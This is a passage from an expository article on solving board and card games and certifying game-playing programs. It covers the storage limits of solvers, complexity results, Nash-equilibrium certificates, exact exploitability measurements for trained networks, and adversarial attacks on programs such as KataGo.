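The same problem arises in Breakthrough, in which players race to get a pawn across the board. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes an unfinished attempt to solve the 6×6 version by working back from the end of the game through every reachable position. The program stores whole sets of positions as flow charts, much as the Connect Four program did. It averaged 49,000 positions per byte, compared with 154 for the checkers database. At its best, it fitted 9.5 × 10^13 positions into less than 8 megabytes. The storage a solution needs therefore depends on more than the number of positions.

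Gravity simplifies Connect Four. A column of six squares can be filled from the bottom in only 127 ways, counting the empty column, so seven columns allow 127^7, or about 5 × 10^14, arrangements. If discs could be placed in any square, there would be 3^42, or about 10^20. Players also have at most seven moves to choose from, and the game must end within 42 ply.

Limit hold'em is manageable because its bet sizes are fixed and its raises are limited. No-limit hold'em lets players choose their bet sizes, which increases the number of information sets from 3 × 10^14 to about 6 × 10^161. Storing even one byte for each would take far more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Both games can be made smaller by merging situations that differ only in the names of the suits. There are 24 ways to rename four suits, and this merging made limit hold'em about 23 times smaller.

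### Why hidden cards cost more

When a checkers program finds a White reply that holds Black to a draw, it can often ignore White's other replies. This is why the forward search had to examine only about one in five million positions.

A poker solver can rarely discard an action early, because the right play with one hand depends on the other hands the player could hold and on how her opponent reacts. An action that loses money against his current strategy may become profitable after he changes it, so discarding it could make the result wrong.

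The program that computed Cepheus stored a number for nearly every possible action and updated all 1.38 × 10^13 information sets in each of its 1,579 rounds. It made about 2 × 10^16 visits in total, about 200 times as many as the forward search for checkers, although limit hold'em is the smaller game.

### Extending the results for small Go boards

Van der Werf and Winands published how many positions their solver, MIGOS, visited for each board. It took 603 million visits to solve 5×5 and 363 billion to solve 4×7, which has three more points. That is an increase by a factor of 602, or about 8.4 for each point. If the growth continued at that rate, the 6×6 board would need

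363 billion × 8.4^8 ≈ 9 × 10^18 visits

Other pairs of boards give very different estimates. Those below assume that each extra point multiplies the work by the same factor. The last column assumes 500,000 visits a second, roughly the speed of MIGOS.

| Boards compared | Growth per point | Visits for 6×6 | Visits for 7×7 | Time for 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 and 5×5 | 2.1 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 2 months |
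| 5×5 and 5×6 | 3.2 | 2 × 10^14 | 10^21 | 16 years |
| 5×5 and 4×7 | 8.4 | 9 × 10^18 | 10^31 | 600,000 years |

The last row is implausible. Each point is empty, black or white, so a 6×6 board has at most 3^36, or 1.5 × 10^17, arrangements. A search of 9 × 10^18 positions would visit each arrangement 60 times on average. The 4×7 board was unusually difficult, partly because long, narrow boards tend to be harder than squarer ones of the same size.

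The first row is probably too low, because 5×5 was unusually easy and needed only one proof. The middle row is the most believable, although its figure for 5×6 includes only the proof that Black wins by at least 4 points. The middle row also agrees with Kharma and Schintke's estimate of at least 10^14 steps for 6×6. At the speed of their machine, 10^21 steps for 7×7 would take more than a million years.

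Extrapolating from smaller boards can badly underestimate the time needed to solve a larger one, as Siefke's work on Konane (Hawaiian checkers) shows. His program solved the 6×6 board in 6.6 seconds and the 7×7 board in 1.28 hours. If solving time had kept growing at the same rate per square, the 8×7 board would have taken less than two days. He stopped the program after 21 days, when it had shown only that one of the first player's opening moves loses.

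The work needed to solve a game also depends on the algorithm. Siefke compared several algorithms on 6×6 Konane, which has 3.7 billion reachable positions, not counting mirror images and rotations. Alpha-beta search created 41% as many nodes as there are positions and took 74 minutes. Depth-first proof-number search needed only 1.2% as many and took 40 seconds. An estimate based on one program may therefore reflect the program's efficiency more than the game's difficulty.

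### What complexity theory implies

Computer scientists have also studied how hard these games become as the board grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go with the basic ko rule in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in at most about 2^p(n) steps, where n is the size of the problem and p(n) is a polynomial such as n² or n³. A complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a program that solved it quickly could solve all the others quickly. These results mean that no program, however fast the computer it runs on, can determine the winner from every position on every size of board in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with n.

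The theorems don't set a minimum amount of work for one fixed board. An 8×8 board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table can hold the answer for each one. Checkers on an n×n board is EXPTIME-complete, yet the 8×8 game has been solved. Exponential growth can also be slow at first. For example, 1.1^n is only about 2.1 when n is 8.

The results also concern arbitrary positions, including artificial ones that mathematicians construct for their proofs. The starting position may be much easier. In Hex, finding the winner from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, so it is one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But a short argument proves that the first player wins from an empty board of any size.

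Siefke notes that Konane is also PSPACE-complete. Every move in Hex fills a cell and every move in Konane removes a stone, so the size of the board limits how many moves either game can last. In chess, checkers and Go, positions can recur, and on large boards a forced win may take an exponential number of moves.

### Forecasts and what happened

In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer predicted that people would probably never solve full-scale poker. Bowling and colleagues proved this wrong for limit hold'em 18 years later, though no-limit hold'em is still unsolved. Koller and Pfeffer were right that linear programming would need far too much memory, but they did not anticipate counterfactual regret minimisation.

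Van der Werf and Winands made the opposite mistake when they predicted in 2009 that someone would solve 6×6 Go within five years. They estimated that MIGOS would need a few years of computing, though they warned that this could be too low by a factor of 100. They were still optimistic because they thought programs could become much better at recognising safe territory.

Winands had made a similar forecast for Lines of Action the year before. The 6×6 board had seemed too difficult in 2002, but his program solved it in 100 hours. That took about 630,000 times as many positions as 5×5, so he assumed that 7×7 would be at least a million times harder again. He then listed four improvements that could make up the difference within ten years:

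- processors ten times faster
- a hundredfold gain from using many processors at once
- another factor of 100 from running for a year instead of four days
- a tenfold improvement in the search

These multiply to exactly a million, which leaves no margin. If each extra square multiplied the work as much as it did between 5×5 and 6×6, 7×7 would be about seven million times harder. No one appears to have solved 7×7 since. Winands also gave 2030 as a best case for solving the standard 8×8 board, if databases of at least 16 pieces became available.

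The checkers team predicted in 2007 that Othello would be the next popular game to be solved, and that it would take considerably more computing than checkers. If Takizawa's proof is correct, they were right. He considers chess a candidate to follow Othello, but thinks it might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### New solutions and chess endgame tables

Most of the games researchers solved in 2025 and 2026 are small. Collapsi is a two-player game on a random layout of 16 cards. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports solving all 15,765,750 essentially different layouts in 92 minutes on 20 cores. A program can find a perfect move in about 0.4 milliseconds, so there is little reason to store the answers. Siefke built complete tables for Konane boards up to 6×6. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* took its strategy for the 5×5 board from a solution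 of 179 million positions. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a smaller version of a single-player puzzle, which has no opponent to exploit a mistake.

The most visible progress in chess has been in endgame tables. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free set covering every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A reader's comment under that Lichess post gives the total as 423,836,835,667,331 positions. That is about ten times as many as in the checkers database, but only about one in 10^30 of all chess positions.

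Complete chess endgame tables still stop at seven pieces. In February 2026, Lichess announced in *Op1* public tables for a large share of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice. These tables are based on work by Marc Bourzutschky and take up 63 tebibytes.

These tables cover positions with a white and a black pawn facing each other on the same file. Neither pawn can pass the other without a capture, so the program can fix both on particular squares and handle one arrangement at a time. The other six pieces have at most 64^6, or about 7 × 10^10, placements. With all eight pieces free to move, there would be up to 64^8, about 4,000 times as many. In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion*, Ajedrecista (2026) estimates that the program needs 82.5 GB of memory at one byte per position, which an ordinary server can hold. For nine pieces with two such pairs of pawns, the figure is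 only 1.2 GB, and another contributor writes that work on those tables is under way.

Exact endgame knowledge makes little difference to how well a top chess program plays. In a test of 50,000 fast games posted in the same discussion, Stockfish scored 49.8% without endgame tables against a copy that used six-piece tables. The tables would help a proof much more, because the search could stop at any position they cover. But chess starts with 32 pieces and doesn't force captures, so a search from the opening would have to follow many long lines in which the players keep most of their pieces.

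## Certifying a player without solving the whole game

Solving chess or 19×19 Go is far out of reach, but certifying a player requires only a strategy and a proven limit on what any opponent can gain against it. Sometimes a short argument or a search of part of the game is enough to prove that limit.

### Arguments that need no search

Hex players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. A full board always has exactly one winner, so there are no draws and one of the players must have a winning strategy.

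John Nash proved that the first player has the winning strategy in Hex. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if she were moving second. If the strategy required a move where the ignored stone stands, she could place a stone anywhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win. The players can't both have a winning strategy, so the second player doesn't have one.

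This argument is called strategy stealing. It gives the value of Hex on every board size but doesn't certify any player, because the strategy the first player would steal doesn't exist. According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), researchers had solved boards up to 10×10 by computer but still had no winning strategy for the original 11×11 board. In Reverse Hex, where whoever connects their sides loses, mathematicians also proved that winning strategies exist without finding them. The program in *A Reverse Hex Solver* (2017) took about seven hours to solve all 18 essentially different openings on a 6×6 board.

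Other arguments do supply a player. In misère Connect Four, the first player to get four in a line loses. Steele and Larremore (2024), in *Misère Connect Four is Solved*, prove that the second player wins on the standard board by always playing directly on top of the first player's last disc:

- Each column has six squares, so she always has to play in an odd row, and the square above is free for him.
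- The two players' discs alternate in every column, so neither can complete a vertical line. A diagonal line of four passes through two odd and two even rows, so neither can complete one of those.
- Each of his discs sits on one of hers. If he ever had four in a horizontal line, she would already have completed the line below it and lost.
- She gets every square of the bottom row, so she must complete a line before the board is full.

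She can hold out longest by leaving the middle column empty. After 36 moves the other six columns are full, and her next disc completes the bottom row.

Allis's Claimeven rule gives the first player the whole bottom row, which helps her in ordinary Connect Four but makes her lose the misère game.

The rule needs a small change on boards with an odd number of rows. The player using it answers a move in the bottom row with another safe move in the bottom row, and answers any other move by playing on top of it. Once the bottom row is full, the rest of the board has an even number of rows, and whoever has to play there first loses. That is the first player if the width is even, and the second player if it is odd, because the first player then takes the last square of the bottom row.

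Steele and Larremore extended the result to every board size and line length. The table covers lines of three or more on boards at least as wide as the line.

| Height | Odd width | Even width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | draw | draw |
| Even | second player wins | second player wins |
| Odd, 3 or more | first player wins | second player wins |

Anyone can learn these rules and check the proof by hand, but few games are this orderly. Steele and Larremore note that misère checkers is still unsolved, even though ordinary checkers has been solved.

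### Certificates from part of a game tree

The proof for checkers leaves out most of the game because it needs only one good move in each position for the player it defends. In games with hidden information, a program can rarely discard a move so easily. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) found a way to leave out parts of these games too.

Their program explores some of the game tree and gives each unexplored branch a lower and an upper bound on what the first player can win there. It then solves the explored part twice:

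1. It sets every unexplored branch to its lower bound. The solution gives the first player a strategy and an amount L that she is sure to get on average.
2. It sets every unexplored branch to its upper bound. The solution gives her opponent a strategy and an amount U that she can't exceed against it.

The game value lies between L and U, and the exploitability of the two strategies, averaged over the seats, is at most (U − L)/2. If L and U are equal, both players are unexploitable, however they play in the unexplored branches.

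Suppose two players, a woman and a man, each secretly choose heads or tails. She wins one unit if their choices match, and he wins one if they don't. He can instead start a side game. Nobody has analysed it, but its rules guarantee her a profit of 1 to 10 units.

If she flips a coin, she breaks even on average when he chooses heads or tails, and she wins at least 1 when he starts the side game. So L is 0. If he flips a coin, she can't do better than break even, so U is also 0. Both strategies are therefore unexploitable, and we can prove this without solving the side game.

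Now suppose she could lose up to 1 unit in the side game. L falls to −1 while U stays at 0, so the program has to explore further. To decide where, it has each player assume that unexplored branches will turn out as well as possible for them. Under that assumption, he would start the side game, so the program explores it next. If she moves first there and can immediately end the side game with a profit of 1 unit, L returns to 0 and the rest of the side game can stay unexplored.

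Zhang and Sandholm tested this method on Goofspiel, in which players bid for a series of prizes, using each number from 1 to k once. In the standard version, players learn who won each prize but not what the other player bid. Zhang and Sandholm also tested the method on versions of Leduc hold'em with more card ranks and no limit on the number of raises.

| Game | Positions in the tree | Explored | Left after removing unnecessary positions |
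|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 bids | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, 5 bids | 55,731 | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 6 bids, all visible | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 5 bids, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

In every case L and U were equal. The Leduc games are infinite because players can keep raising forever, so the table counts only positions with at most 12 raises in a row. The program never needed positions beyond that limit, so it solved an infinite game exactly from a finite part of it.

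These savings are much smaller than in checkers, and leaving out even 97% of the tree would not bring no-limit hold'em within reach.

The minimum size of a certificate depends mostly on what the players learn during the game. With perfect information and no chance, a certificate, like a proof tree, can at best be about the square root of the size of the game tree. If each player makes a single secret choice, a certificate with a small tolerance can be almost as small, because each player can come close to an equilibrium by mixing only a few options. The same holds for longer games in which players learn very little as they play.

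Zhang and Sandholm also found a game that has no small certificate. Two players choose heads or tails many times in a row. He sees each of her choices afterwards, but she never sees his. If she favours any pattern, he can exploit it, so she has to stay close to random after every possible history. The certificate therefore has to include almost all her sequences of choices, combined with all his possible replies. If the tree has N endings, a certificate with tolerance ε needs about N^(1 − cε) positions for some constant c, which is nearly the whole tree when ε is small.

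Yet she can easily make herself unexploitable by flipping a fair coin every time, because she then matches him half the time whatever he does. A strategy can therefore have a one-line proof even when the game tree has no small certificate.

Even when a small certificate exists, it can be hard to find. A program without guidance may search the important branches last, and Zhang and Sandholm proved that its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest certificate.

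The original method also assumes that a program can jump to any position and is given the probability of every chance event. Later that year, Zhang and Sandholm removed both assumptions in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020). Their program plays complete games from the start and estimates the probabilities from what happens. It widens the bounds on each branch to allow for errors in these estimates, then narrows them as it plays more games. After t games, the bounds are correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2/t². After 1,000 games, they therefore have at most a 2 in a million chance of being wrong.

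### Exact best responses to trained networks

Computing a best response to any strategy gives that strategy's exact exploitability and takes much less computation than solving the game. In limit hold'em, computing Cepheus took roughly 4,000 times as much processor time as computing one best response. This is why researchers could calculate programs' exact exploitability four years before anyone had essentially solved the game.

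Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, did the same for neural networks that learn by playing. They used a dice game and four board games in which players can't see each other's moves. Phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, with dark hex played here on a 3×3 board. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose another one or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn.

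Their program records a network's move probabilities in every information set and computes a best response to them. On a 24-core processor, this takes 27 seconds for either version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds for dark hex. OpenSpiel, the standard research software, ran out of memory on the same machine, which has 256 GB.

Rudolph and colleagues trained networks with seven learning methods, in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so an exploitability of 1 means the best response wins every game from both seats. One method, PSRO, repeatedly trains a new network to beat a mixture of earlier ones. The table gives PSRO's median exploitability over 50 combinations of settings. The last column is for discounted CFR, which is a variant of the regret method behind Cepheus and stores its strategy in a lookup table instead of a network.

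| Game | States | Information sets | PSRO, median | Discounted CFR, 512 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| 3×3 dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 | less than 0.000001 |
| Abrupt 3×3 dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 1 | 0.001 |

The best networks came from policy gradient methods, which gradually make successful moves more likely. Networks trained with one of these methods, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex after 10 million steps. For an opponent, averaging 0.14 a game is equivalent to winning 57% of games and losing 43%. These networks are hundreds of times more exploitable than the strategies that discounted CFR found.

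The exact measurements also showed that PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, can do better than an earlier result suggested. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), PPO had an approximate exploitability of 0.90 in phantom tic-tac-toe after 10 million steps, worse than the 0.78 of a player who moves at random. Rudolph and colleagues found that PPO did about as well as MMD with suitable settings. The most important setting seems to be the reward for keeping play random, which worked best at 0.05 to 0.2. Common software sets it between 0 and 0.01, which may make the trained network too predictable.

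3×3 dark hex has a simpler certificate. Rudolph and colleagues describe a first-player strategy that wins every game, which they checked by calculating its average result against an opponent who moves at random. A random opponent has some chance of playing every legal sequence of moves, so if any sequence let the opponent avoid defeat, the average would be below 1, the score for a win. The average is exactly 1, so no opponent can avoid losing. They suspect that on the 4×4 board, no first-player strategy without randomness wins every game.

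A proof that a training method converges can't replace these measurements. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version of its method reaches an equilibrium, but lists no guarantee for the practical version that trains networks. For larger games such as Battleship and no-limit hold'em, it compares programs by playing them against each other. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains players partly on games simulated by a network that has learned the rules from experience. Its convergence guarantee assumes an idealised model of the game, so it doesn't cover a player trained on a faulty model.

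### Searching for an exploit

When a game is too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, they can build an attacker and use its average winnings as a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

The table shows how the winnings of local best response, Lisý and Bowling's attacker for no-limit hold'em, varied with the bets it could make. The first three programs played in competitions. The last distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips. All figures are in mbb/g.

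| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The attacker sometimes won less when it was allowed to bet in more rounds. With 56 bet sizes, it won 5,062 mbb/g from Hyperborean when it bet only in the last two rounds, but 619 mbb/g when it could bet throughout. Because it is greedy, it tends to bet too early, before it has much information about the other player's cards.

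The full-card program shows most clearly why a failed attack does not prove that a player is hard to exploit. The attacker lost 536 mbb/g when limited to the program's own bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also computed an exact best response within this simplified game, and it won only 90 mbb/g. But with other bet sizes the attacker won 2,403 mbb/g, because the program had to treat each new size as one of its own. Neither the failed attack nor the exact result for the simplified game gave an upper bound on the program's losses in the full game.

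*DeepStack* (2017) used the same attacker, since no-limit hold'em is too large for computing an exact best response. Researchers can also train an attacker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained this way against Solly, a program that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker, and treats their winnings as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against every player tested, including players trained with PSRO.

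Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they are not good at Go in general. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones and doesn't respond to the threat against it until it is too late. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

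If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.94 a game. If the attacker plays each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94, compared with 1 for a program that always resigns. KataGo had beaten strong players for years without anyone discovering this weakness.

Wang and colleagues report that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Even a defence that survived every attack tried would not establish an upper bound on KataGo's exploitability.

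### When a certificate is also a solution

A player can have a complete certificate in an unsolved game. For example, even a terrible player who always folds in no-limit hold'em can't lose more than 750 mbb/g on average.

If two strategies, one for each seat, are both provably unexploitable, they form an equilibrium and so weakly solve the game, whether the proof came from written rules, part of a tree or a full search. If their average exploitability is at most some small ε, they nearly solve the game and fix its value to within 2ε, as Cepheus does for limit hold'em.

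Certifying a player in only one seat can take less work than solving the whole game. In games like tic-tac-toe, where an extra mark never hurts the player who has it, strategy stealing proves that the first player can get at least a draw, so the second player cannot force a win. A second player whose strategy guarantees a draw is therefore unexploitable, even if nobody knows how the first player should play.
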